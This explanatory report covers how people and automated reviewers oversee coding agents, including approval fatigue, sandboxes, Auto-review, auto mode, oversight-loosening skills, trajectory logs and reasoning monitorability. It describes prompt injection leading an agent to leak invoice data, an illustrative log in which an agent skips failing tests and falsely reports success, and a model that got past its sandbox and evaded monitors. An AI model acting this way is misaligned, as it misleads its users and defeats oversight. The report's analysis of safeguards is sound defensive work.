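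This result follows from Turan's assumption that people tire, so it isn't evidence that they do. About two-thirds of the actions were dangerous by his own labels, a far higher share than a developer would normally see. In his model, a reviewer who hasn't tired yet catches every dangerous action, whereas Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% early in a session.

Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of when fewer prompts would help. Suppose the shop's agent makes 60 requests and the last one is dangerous. The developer has about a 5% chance of stopping it if the harness asks about all 60, and about a 17% chance if the harness asks about only ten, including the dangerous one. A harness that selects which requests to show may leave out the dangerous one, but the developer is still better off with the shorter list unless that happens more than about 70% of the time (1 − 5/17). This assumes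 that the number of prompts caused the fall in the catch rate in Anthropic's experiment, which isn't certain.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from another simulation with assumed levels of fatigue. The best approval policy depended on how quickly people tired, and reducing the number of prompts helped only if the important ones remained.

A controlled study of programmers suggests that attention can fade quickly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed tasks with a coding agent whose code sometimes had a hidden fault, which the supplied checks missed, and sometimes a visible one, which made the checks fail. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults immediately after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it needs repeating.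 The participants were also judging code rather than commands. They didn't realise how much they had missed, since in 34 of the 43 cases where a hidden fault remained, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

But fewer prompts don't always lead to better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent took 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven of them went beyond what the person had asked for, such as reading their private messages.

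People who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of the seven unrequested actions. Another group first set standing rules to allow, refuse or ask about four kinds of action, which reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9. This group's blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower. Most of their rules told the agent to ask, and they then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions it asked about. Setting rules may have made people feel protected, though Yan's study can't establish this. The study was also too short to test fatigue over 50 or more prompts, and some people in the group with rules joined later and weren't randomly assigned.

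### What a better prompt adds

Yan's participants had no technical training, yet they caught far more than Anthropic's testers. They read plain-language descriptions, such as "Read recent bank transactions", instead of shell commands. Their task was also to supervise an agent, and they were supposed to refuse more than a third of its actions. Anthropic's testers believed they were in an ordinary coding study and saw one dangerous command among many routine requests. The gap between 13.6% and 59.6% therefore can't be due to the wording alone.

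*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested the content of the prompt more directly. In one example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice records into a report. The agent then asks for permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks safe to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

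Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved (%) | Safe requests approved (%) | Median time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0 | 91.7 | 16.3 |
| The exact details as well | 43.3 | 90.0 | 23.4 |
| The user's instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5 | 87.5 | 38.6 |
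| The same facts, linked to a statement of the consequence | 24.2 | 85.8 | 33.2 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", seemed to help further, but after adjustment its effect could have been anything from a 20-point improvement to a 4-point worsening. Half the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, which probably made them more suspicious than they would be at work.

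Better prompts take longer to read. Fifty of them, at 33 seconds each, would take almost 28 minutes, compared with less than 14 for the short descriptions. A developer is unlikely to spend that long on routine requests, so detailed prompts are practical only if the harness requests approval less often. Detailed prompts also depend on software that records what the agent did, because an agent's own description of a command could be wrong.

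### Why plans may get more scrutiny

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users usually see a plan before the work starts, when they are already thinking about the task. The plan describes the work in ordinary language, so they can compare it with what they wanted without predicting what a command will do. Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, because the agent hasn't changed anything yet.

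This fits the problems developers look for. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, 54% because it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky command. Developers can spot the first two problems in a plan if they understand the task, even if they don't know shell commands.

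The user may also be the only person who has that knowledge. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that people have to stay involved because requests such as "fix this bug" leave out context that no model can supply. For example, an agent might propose deleting an online shop's old orders to make the cart page faster. The agent couldn't tell from the code or the request that the owner needs those orders for a tax return, but the owner would probably object after reading the plan.

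Rejecting a plan can also rule out a whole approach, whereas refusing a command stops only that command. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex while debugging. The agent then stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still complying with those refusals. If the owner refuses a command to delete the old orders, the agent may look for another way to remove them. Rejecting the plan with an explanation at least puts the reason in the agent's prompt.

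But a high rejection rate doesn't show that people catch more danger in plans. Users may have rejected many safe plans because they wanted to change them. Anthropic measured how many people noticed a hidden dangerous command, but none of these studies did the same with a dangerous step in a plan. A plan also leaves out most of the commands the agent will run. The owner would probably approve "Repair the cart total and run the tests" even if the tests would empty the live database.

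## How far can sandboxes and automated reviewers stand in for human approval?

Together, a sandbox and an automated reviewer can replace almost all routine approvals. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 agent actions at OpenAI, only three needed human approval. But automated reviewers missed 7% to 17% of dangerous actions in several tests run by their developers. Neither a sandbox nor a reviewer can supply a fact that only the user knows.

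### What a sandbox limits

A sandbox for the shop's agent might let it change the shop's code and download libraries from one site, with no access to other folders and no copy of the payment key. If the agent tries to do anything else, the command fails, whether the agent made a mistake or followed planted instructions.

The operating system has to enforce these limits because the model may misinterpret or lose an instruction, and the harness can't monitor the programs that a command launches. Those programs still have to request files and network connections through the operating system, which can block the requests.

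NVIDIA's January 2026 guidance lists three limits as mandatory. The agent must not be able to connect to arbitrary sites, write files outside the project folder, or change the configuration files of agent tools. The network limit makes it harder to send out stolen data. The other two stop the agent from leaving behind a file that later runs outside the sandbox. Under the guidance, the agent can't change the configuration files even with the user's approval, so the user has to edit them by hand. For most other exceptions, NVIDIA recommends requiring a new approval each time.

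Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that a sandbox's file and network limits depend on each other. An agent with unrestricted network access could send out any credentials it can read, and an agent that can change any file could undo the network limit. Credentials can also stay outside the sandbox, so that the agent can use an account without holding them. In the web version of Claude Code, a separate program holds the user's Git credentials and adds them only after checking that the agent is uploading to the permitted destination.

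Sandboxing reduced approval prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use, because the agent could run commands inside the sandbox without asking. If long runs of prompts wear people down, this should help them pay attention to the prompts that remain. Anthropic describes the reduction as safe, but it doesn't report how it measured the figure or whether harmful actions became less common.

A sandbox can work as designed and still let data out. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes how files left the sandbox of Claude Cowork, the company's agent for office work, through a destination that the rules permitted. Anthropic has fixed the fault, and now assumes that permitting a destination permits everything the agent could do there. A sandbox also does little to protect the files inside it, so the shop's agent could still delete a week of unsaved changes to the code.

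### What the limits cost in feedback

Suppose one of the shop's tests contacts the payment provider's practice service. If the sandbox blocks the network, the test fails with a connection error, and the agent can't tell from it whether the checkout works. The agent might mistake the error for a fault in the shop's code and write a workaround. A test that needs a database on another machine fails the same way.

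GitHub added a local sandbox to the app for its coding agent, Copilot, as a public preview. According to ilsoftware.it's *GitHub Copilot aggiunge una sandbox locale*, the sandbox's network limits can interfere with installing packages, calling online services and running development servers. When a command needs more access than the sandbox policy allows, Copilot can offer to run it outside the sandbox, though a company can prohibit this. If the computer can't enforce the policy, the command fails instead of running without protection.

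The shop's developer could restore most of the lost feedback by putting a disposable database of invented orders inside the sandbox, along with a program that imitates the payment provider. The agent could then press the checkout button or empty the database without harming a customer. But someone has to build and maintain these substitutes, and a test against an imitation is weaker evidence than a test against the real service.

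Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic moved some tools outside the virtual machine, partly because they needed databases on the user's own computer that they couldn't reach from inside it. The virtual machine had also hidden the agent's activity from customers' security software.

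None of these companies reports how many tasks an agent fails because of its sandbox. The sandbox may cause few failures on small repairs, since running tests changed few outcomes there. It probably causes more when the task is to install a project or connect it to another service.

### A second agent at the edge of the sandbox

When an agent needs something outside the sandbox, the harness can send the request to another model instead of a person. OpenAI added this option to Codex in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The coding agent requests permission for one action, such as downloading a library. A separate agent considers the user's request, the surroundings, the security policy and the likely effect, then approves or refuses. The sandbox stays the same, and according to OpenAI's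 *Auto-review* guide, the feature changes the reviewer without granting new permissions.

The table shows the illustrative sample from OpenAI's internal use.

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewer | 720 |
| Approved by the reviewer | 713 |
| Refused by the reviewer | 7 |
| Refused, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Refused, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

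Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720 requests, so the sample shows how rarely Auto-review interrupts people, but it gives little evidence of how well the reviewer judges requests. In a separate test, the reviewer refused 0.9% of requests that users had approved. At that rate, it would refuse six or seven of 720 ordinary requests, so the seven refusals here are about what one would expect even if no request was dangerous. The sample also doesn't show whether any of the 713 approved actions did harm.

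OpenAI's real traffic contains few dangerous actions, so Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer mainly on artificial ones. It refused 90.3% of overeager actions, in which an agent goes beyond what the user wanted by, for example, weakening a security setting or doing something irreversible. It refused 99.3% of actions that resulted from prompt injection, but this figure covers only three kinds of attack and falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. The researchers say most of the extra misses weren't serious, and that they often agreed with the reviewer.

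A refusal is also feedback, because the agent receives the reason and can change its plan. OpenAI instructs the agent to find a safer alternative instead of another route to the same result. But an agent that ignores this instruction can keep trying. If the reviewer caught 90% of dangerous requests and judged each one independently, at least one of three would get through about 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). Codex therefore stops the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews.

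### A thousand requests, five of them dangerous

Suppose the shop's agent makes 1,000 requests over several months and five are dangerous. A reviewer that catches 90% of dangerous requests and wrongly refuses 1% of harmless ones would produce these averages:

- dangerous requests caught: 5 × 0.90 = 4.5
- dangerous requests missed: 5 × 0.10 = 0.5
- harmless requests refused: 995 × 0.01 ≈ 10

Given five dangerous commands, a person who caught them at the rate of Anthropic's paid testers would stop fewer than one on average. An automated reviewer with a 90% chance of catching each command would stop more, but it would still miss at least one about 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵), if its misses were independent. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the missed command can reach. A sandbox that blocks access to the live database limits the damage when either a person or an automated reviewer misses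 a command.

About 31% of the refusals in this example are correct (4.5 of 14.5). If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, the share would fall to about 8%. A developer who can override refusals might then learn that most refusals are wrong and stop reading the reasons for them, much as people stop reading approval prompts.

### What auto mode checks

Claude Code's auto mode began as a preview in March 2026 and became available to all users in July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). It reviews more than Codex's Auto-review, which skips shell commands that stay inside the sandbox. It sends most shell commands to its reviewer, even if they run inside a sandbox. Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit code inside the project without review, because those edits appear in the diff. Users can exempt particular commands, but auto mode ignores exemptions as broad as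 "allow anything run through Python".

Anthropic instructs the reviewer to judge an action by its real effect, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer has to consider what the script does. It has more than twenty default rules for what to block, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk, switching off logging or searching stored credentials for ones that work. The reviewer then checks whether the user authorised this particular action. A request to "clean up old branches" doesn't authorise the agent to delete the shared copies that colleagues use.

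This reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. The agent therefore can't argue for its own proposal, and instructions planted in a web page don't reach the reviewer directly. A second system scans tool output for planted instructions and warns the agent about them. However, the reviewer's limited view leaves it without some relevant context. If the agent cancels a computing job by number, the reviewer can't tell whether the number came from a search or a guess.

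OpenAI instead lets its reviewer see the agent's visible messages and relevant tool output. When Anthropic tried something similar, its reviewer missed more overeager actions. The reviewer missed the fewest when Anthropic also hid the user's messages, but it then blocked things users had plainly asked for.

Auto mode reviews actions in two stages to save time and avoid needless refusals. The first is a fast yes-or-no check that tends to block. If it flags an action, the model reasons about the action before deciding whether to block it. The table gives the error rates in percent.

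| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5 | 6.6 | 1.8 |
| Both stages | 0.4 | 17 | 5.7 |

The second stage cuts the number of harmless actions blocked from about 850 to 40 in 10,000, but more than doubles the misses. The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for ordinary work because it was measured on actions from real sessions. There were only 52 of these actions, so the estimate is imprecise, with a rough 95% interval of 9% to 30%.

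In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the automated reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who reads the approval request is well placed to avoid this mistake. The shop's owner, for example, knows whether "tidy up the orders" meant the made-up orders in the test database or every order older than a year.

When auto mode blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If it is running unattended, it stops instead.

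### Tests by outsiders, and the gain in output

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve auto mode, mainly by giving the reviewer more information about the project it was protecting. Apollo then tested it again, including on attacks that Anthropic had not seen. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

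The unseen attacks are the better evidence because Anthropic could not prepare for them. Auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If it had started from a 12% miss rate on this set too, the new rate would be just under 8% (0.5 × 12% + 0.02 × 88%). The improvement therefore seems to apply beyond the attacks Apollo had shared. Anthropic warns that neither figure is a miss rate for ordinary use, since Apollo designed the attacks to find the reviewer's weaknesses.

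Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, using 72 scenarios run ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against recent Claude models without a reviewer, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate without a reviewer or sandbox was 19.03%, so its safeguards stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The test is better evidence about the models than about the two reviewers. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

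Fully independent evidence is scarce. Yan cites one stress test, AmPermBench, which found that automated permission systems missed some cases where an agent exceeded its authority after receiving a deliberately ambiguous request.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that auto mode also lets Claude work nine times longer between interruptions than the previous default did. Business customers who use it submit about 25% more pull requests, but auto mode may not account for all of the difference, because these users chose to switch it on, and people who hand long tasks to agents may already have been submitting more. Anthropic doesn't report how many pull requests the same people submitted before they switched, or how many of the extra ones their colleagues accepted.

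One customer, the payroll company Gusto, found that about 10% of its sessions included a refusal. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the reviewer is useful, but the refusals could equally be false alarms. If auto mode wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one refusal (1 − 0.996²⁶).

### Sending doubtful requests back to a person

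In GitHub Copilot's assisted permissions, which GitHub (2026) released to all users in October, a model evaluates each request to run a command, access a file path or open a web address. The model lets requests proceed if it considers them clearly safe and sends the rest to the user, without refusing any itself.

In the example of 1,000 requests, about fifteen would reach the developer. The developer would spend a few seconds approving each of the ten harmless ones, and the agent would not have to change its plan. But the four or five dangerous ones would also run if the developer approved them.

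Yan's study of people outside the software industry suggests how much can go wrong at that step. In one group, a model sorted the agent's 18 actions beforehand and passed ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the task. These participants still blocked only 53.9% of the seven, slightly fewer than the 59.6% blocked by people who were asked to approve every action. They saw eight fewer prompts each but were no safer. Developers may do better with commands they understand, but an automated reviewer that only refers actions to a person still depends on that person's judgment.

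The quality of Copilot's sorting is unknown. *GitHub Copilot lets AI approve its own terminal commands* (Rojas, 2026) notes that GitHub hasn't published the rules its model uses or how often people later overrule it. Companies can block the mode that allows everything while keeping assisted permissions. A company that relies on assisted permissions in unattended runs should check that they are active, because if Copilot can't switch them on, it prints a warning and continues.

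### Rules that people write in advance

A rule can settle a decision before the agent starts work only if its author is willing to commit to an answer. In Yan's study, 35 participants each wrote one rule for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. As a result, they made most of the harmful decisions during the task, individually approving 133 of the 148 unrequested actions the agent carried out for them.

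Only ten of the 35 people chose "Never" for private information, though it would not have blocked any required action. They couldn't have known this beforehand, and the categories were broad. A rule against deleting anything, for example, would stop the agent from deleting a temporary file as well as a customer's order. Yan suggests narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one particular person.

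A rule also needs a mechanism that applies it. Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) compared Claude Code, given rules in an instruction file that the model reads and may overlook, with Hedwig, an agent whose harness enforces the rules. Each agent made 11 changes to a small program for an imaginary developer who wanted to approve certain kinds of change. A model acting as judge decided that four changes required approval. Claude Code asked about two of them. Hedwig asked about all four, and also about two that didn't need approval.

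Eleven changes are far too few to estimate how often either approach fails. Hedwig also adjusts how often it requests approval based on the developer's past decisions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of enforcement. This adjustment is also risky, because a developer who approves requests without reading them would train the harness to request approval less often.

### Instructions that tell agents not to ask

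Some instruction files deliberately reduce oversight. A skill is a file of reusable instructions that an agent loads for a certain kind of task, and developers copy skills from one another. In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, Sanko and Tian (2026) examined 1.53 million English-language skills from public projects. About one in seventeen contained an instruction that loosened human control, such as "Proceed without asking the user". Nearly three times as many contained an instruction that tightened it.

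Most of these loosening instructions are probably there for convenience. The most common kind adds an option to a command that skips its confirmation prompt. But 70.1% of the instructions apply unconditionally, when their authors could have limited them to, say, automated tests. Skills that install packages or run shell code had about 1.8 times the odds of loosening oversight, compared with other skills that contain a similar amount of language about it. A developer who copies a skill to install the shop's software may also copy an instruction to skip the confirmations.

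The researchers trained a classifier to find these instructions, and it missed about 39% of the examples they had labelled by hand, so the true number of affected skills is probably higher. Two security scanners for skills did worse. The better one found 46% of the loosening instructions, and only 27% of its warnings were correct. Many of the false warnings were about instructions that made agents more careful.

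Sanko and Tian counted files, so their study doesn't show how often agents load these skills or obey them. An instruction that loosens oversight can stop an agent from choosing to ask for approval, but it can't change a limit that the operating system enforces. Fixing the original skills may be most effective, because 2.4% of the groups of near-identical skills with loosening instructions accounted for half of the affected copies. People who edited a copy also rarely changed what it said about oversight.

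### Which decisions suit each control

These controls differ in the information they can use, so each suits a different kind of decision.

| Control | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Whether any program can reach a file, site or credential | Whether a permitted action is what the user wanted |
| Fixed rule | Actions that are always or never acceptable | Actions that are acceptable only in some cases |
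| Automated reviewer | Whether one action seems to fit the request | Facts missing from the session, and actions it doesn't review |
| Person | Whether the result is what they want | Effects that the request doesn't show, or that they don't read about |

For the shop, the sandbox could keep the payment key out of the agent's reach, and a rule could forbid any change to the live database. An automated reviewer could judge whether a new library fits the task, but only the owner can decide whether the old orders are still needed.

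The developers of these reviewers don't claim that their tools can replace every human decision. Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review "should not be treated as a guarantee of security". They add that it doesn't protect against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or act inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check actions. Anthropic says that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and that someone who already reviews every action carefully might be less safe with it.

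Some experienced users make a similar distinction. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Gusto who uses auto mode for most work but checks each action himself when Claude is changing live systems. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare company, has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose to feature these customers, so their practices don't show what most users do. Their exceptions are practical because changes to live systems and messages are hard to undo, and may be few enough for a person to read each one properly.

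## What can people learn afterwards from the record of an agent's actions?

The record of an agent's actions shows which checks it ran, which ones failed and what it did next, none of which is usually visible in the finished code. But people find these records hard to read, and better displays have had mixed effects on how many errors people catch. Automated reviewers help, though in some tests they miss most problems. Any review after the fact also comes too late to prevent an irreversible action.

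### What the log contains and what it misses

Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, write a trajectory as

τ = ⟨*u*₀, (*m*₁, *c*₁, *o*₁), …, (*m*ₖ, *c*ₖ, *o*ₖ), *m*_final⟩.

The record starts with the user's request, *u*₀. In each of the *k* rounds that follow, the agent writes a message *m*, makes a tool call *c* and receives an observation *o*, such as test output. The record ends with the agent's closing report.

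*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) lists other events that companies can log, such as approval decisions, the use of outside tools, and the connections that network rules allowed or blocked. An ordinary security log might show that a file changed, but not what the user had asked for. When security software flags something Codex did, an AI triage agent reads the Codex logs and sends its analysis to OpenAI's security team, which decides whether the behaviour was expected, a harmless mistake or a real problem. OpenAI doesn't report how often the triage agent is right.

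The harness writes the log, so the entries don't depend on the agent's account of its work. But the log, like the agent's prompt, leaves out any effect that a command doesn't print. It can also miss what happens on another company's machines. If the shop's agent asks the payment provider to cancel an order, the log shows the request and the reply, but not whether the provider emailed the customer.

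The reply can also be wrong. *AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) describes a tool that reported success for an edit it had never applied. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a study participant believed a log that listed three items as added to a shopping cart, but the agent had added only two.

### Telling a pass from a skipped test

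If an agent only writes code, a reviewer has the code and the agent's claims about it. If the agent also runs its checks, the reviewer can compare those claims with the results. In this invented log, the shop's agent tries to repair the cart:

```
1  run     npm test
   output  41 passed, 1 failed
           same mug added twice: expected 8, received 44
2  edit    src/cart.js (1 line changed)
3  run     npm test
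   output  41 passed, 1 failed
           same mug added twice: expected 8, received 44
4  run     npm test -- --exclude tests/cart.test.js
   output  36 passed
5  report  Fixed the cart total. All tests pass.
```

After a real repair, the third entry would show "42 passed", but here the same test fails again. The agent then leaves out the whole file of cart tests. The total falls from 42 tests to 36, so the reviewer can tell that six didn't run. The agent skipped them with a command option, so the diff shows only a plausible one-line change to the cart's code.

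Skipping tests may be uncommon in ordinary work. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) examined 504 steps by four coding agents and found no case where an agent had marked an existing test to be skipped. It confirmed 13 cases where agents claimed more than they had achieved. A search for skip markers would miss the example above, because no test file changed.

The agent's report can be wrong even when its verdict is right. In one experiment in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026), all 122 verdicts the agents delivered were correct, but 16 responses misreported facts. A reviewer should therefore read the test output itself. The record of a failed run often contains a warning that the agents ignored. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 72% of failed runs contained earlier information that contradicted the error. In 88% of those runs, or about 63%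 of all failed runs (0.72 × 0.88), no agent acted on it.

A log can also show when an agent should have stopped, while the final code from a failed repair would show only that it failed. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents repair tasks with obstacles such as a source folder that they couldn't edit. When only a person could remove the obstacle, the agents had enough evidence of the problem after about 7.5 steps on average, but they made another 38.9 tool calls. Every unsafe request that the researchers detected in these runs, such as an attempt to read protected credentials, came after the agents had that evidence.

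Giving the agents a tool for handing the problem to a person cut the later calls to 17.5. But a model rated 35.7% of the agents' handover reports as not fully describing the work already done and what the agent had verified. The person taking over would have to find the missing details in the log.

### How well people read these records

A single run can produce more than a million tokens of log. Hutter and Pradel built AgentStepper to make such records easier to follow. It displays two parallel conversations, one between the agent's program and the model and the other between the program and its tools. It also gives a one-sentence summary of each event and shows how the code changed after each tool call.

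The AgentStepper study had twelve participants, half of them computer science students and half PhD candidates. Six used AgentStepper and six read the raw logs in a code editor. Everyone had 25 minutes to answer 14 questions about a run in which an agent added a feature to a finance program, then got stuck repeating the same edit. They also had 12 minutes for each of two other runs to find the harness bug that had made the agent fail.

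| Measure | Raw logs | AgentStepper |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the 14 questions (median) | 64% | 67% |
| Bugs found | 2 of 12 | 6 of 10 |
| Average frustration, out of 7 | 5.4 | 2.4 |

The researchers excluded one AgentStepper user from the bug tasks because that person had worked with those agents before. The three-point difference in comprehension was not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that the display helped people understand what the agent had done.

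The results for finding bugs are more promising, but less certain than Hutter and Pradel suggest. On each of the two tasks, three of the five people using AgentStepper found the bug, compared with one of the six using raw logs. Hutter and Pradel call both differences statistically significant. But with only four successes among eleven people, a gap at least this large in AgentStepper's favour would appear on a given task about 20% of the time even if the tool made no difference. The participants were also looking for faults in the harness, which is a different job from deciding whether to accept an agent's code.

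Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied an agent that uses a web browser to find information and complete tasks. In their final experiment, with twelve people, a new display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy rose by only 0.18, which the researchers don't consider meaningful. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident in the wrong answer than people using the old display. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable, so a tidy record could make reviewers too trusting.

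Developers rarely have 25 minutes to spend on each run. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with 17 developers who described spot-checking agents' work instead of reviewing all of it. For the shop's cart, a useful spot check would be to compare the command and number of tests in the last test run with those in the first.

### Automated code review, with and without the log

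Another model can do some of this reading. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the code reviewer that OpenAI trained for Codex. The reviewer can search the whole project and run code, so it uses execution feedback too. With these abilities, GPT-5 found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the diff.

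They trained the reviewer to put precision, the share of its comments that are correct, ahead of recall, the share of real problems that it finds. They express the value of a comment as

*P*(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − *P*(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a reviewer's comment has a 50% chance of being right and would save an hour if it is. Checking it takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. The comment's expected value is 0.5 × 60 − 5 − 0.5 × 10 = 20 minutes. A comment about style that would save 4 minutes has an expected value of −2.4 minutes, even if it is 90% likely to be right. A reviewer that reports everything it notices can therefore waste people's time even when most of its comments are correct.

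The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by the cloud version of Codex. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests and 52.7% overall. These response rates are only a rough guide to the reviewer's precision, because an author may ignore a correct comment or follow a wrong one.

The reviewer found a large share of the serious problems that authors had already confirmed, using a small fraction of the tokens it took to write the code. But with fewer tokens, its performance fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code. The test included only problems that were already known. Trębacz and colleagues warn teams not to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

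That reviewer worked from the code. Luo and colleagues tested whether a reviewer finds more problems when it also has the trajectory. They collected 339 programs written by three models for 113 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol compared each program with a hidden reference solution and wrote 882 comments describing problems. The same model then reviewed the programs in two harnesses without seeing the solutions or comments. The table shows the average share of the 882 problems that it found.

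| What the reviewer used | Problems found (%) |
|---|---|
| Code change and project only | 23.03 |
| Full trajectory as well | 25.87 |
| Trajectory, but only after a first look at the code | 27.08 |
| Its own selection of evidence from the trajectory | 27.83 |
| The request and the agent's messages, without commands or output | 29.03 |
| A list of questions linked to evidence in the trajectory | 30.35 |

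Reviewers with the full trajectory opened only about 10% of its text, which may be why it helped so little. The list of questions directed reviewers to particular doubts. In one case, an agent working on FastAPI, a framework for web services, had failed a test about which of two settings should take priority, then fixed the code, and 11 tests passed. Using this history, the reviewer checked the same rule in a more deeply nested case and found that the code still failed.

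Some of the gain may come from seeing the user's request, which was missing for the reviewers that saw only the code but available to all the others in the trajectory. The study would need a condition with only the code and the request to separate this effect from that of the rest of the trajectory. It also measured recall but not the share of false comments, so reviewers that found more problems may also have made more false comments. The agent's messages helped more on average than the full log, even without any output to confirm them, so they seem useful mainly as claims to test.

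### Harmless steps in a harmful sequence

A reviewer who judges each action separately can miss harm that comes from the whole sequence. In the earlier example from Hossain and colleagues, sending the auditor a report looked safe unless the reviewer knew that the agent had copied full invoice records into it.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two similar problems from limited internal use of an unreleased model that can work alone for very long periods. In one case, the user had told the model to post its results only on Slack. The model got past its sandbox and also posted them to a public GitHub project whose instructions asked for results there. In the other, it tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem and kept trying after a control had blocked it. OpenAI concludes that each step can look acceptable even when the sequence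 leads to a result that nobody would approve.

OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the failures, and trained the model to remember instructions better during long sessions. It also added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it develops. If the model seems to be breaking a user's instruction or a safety limit, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

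OpenAI tested these changes by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated all the missed ones low in severity. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every program the model had permission to stop on that machine. It timed out before it could run, so its low rating may partly reflect luck.

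OpenAI then restored limited access and reports no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the following weeks. That is encouraging, but OpenAI gives no counts for the replay. The replayed situations also came from known incidents, and a monitor may do worse on a kind of failure that its developers haven't seen.

### When written reasoning reveals less

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and OpenAI's monitors read it along with the actions. The reasoning can help when an action has several possible purposes. For example, an agent that reads the shop's orders might be looking for the cart bug or collecting addresses, and its reasoning may show which.

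An agent's reasoning has become less reliable as evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's and less likely to contain incriminating information. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* notes that the model's system card calls the change a "substantial decrease". When OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection during tests, the company's monitors sometimes missed sabotage.

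OpenAI also says that Astra respects safety limits better than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. If the flags relied on written reasoning, some of the drop could be because misbehaviour had become harder to see. METR feared this would happen with future models when it tested Sol. OpenAI's other tests also favour Astra.

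Several AI safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were alarmed by a design change in Astra, mainly because other companies might take it further until people can't read a model's reasoning at all. OpenAI says its results show the need for auditing methods that don't depend on written reasoning.

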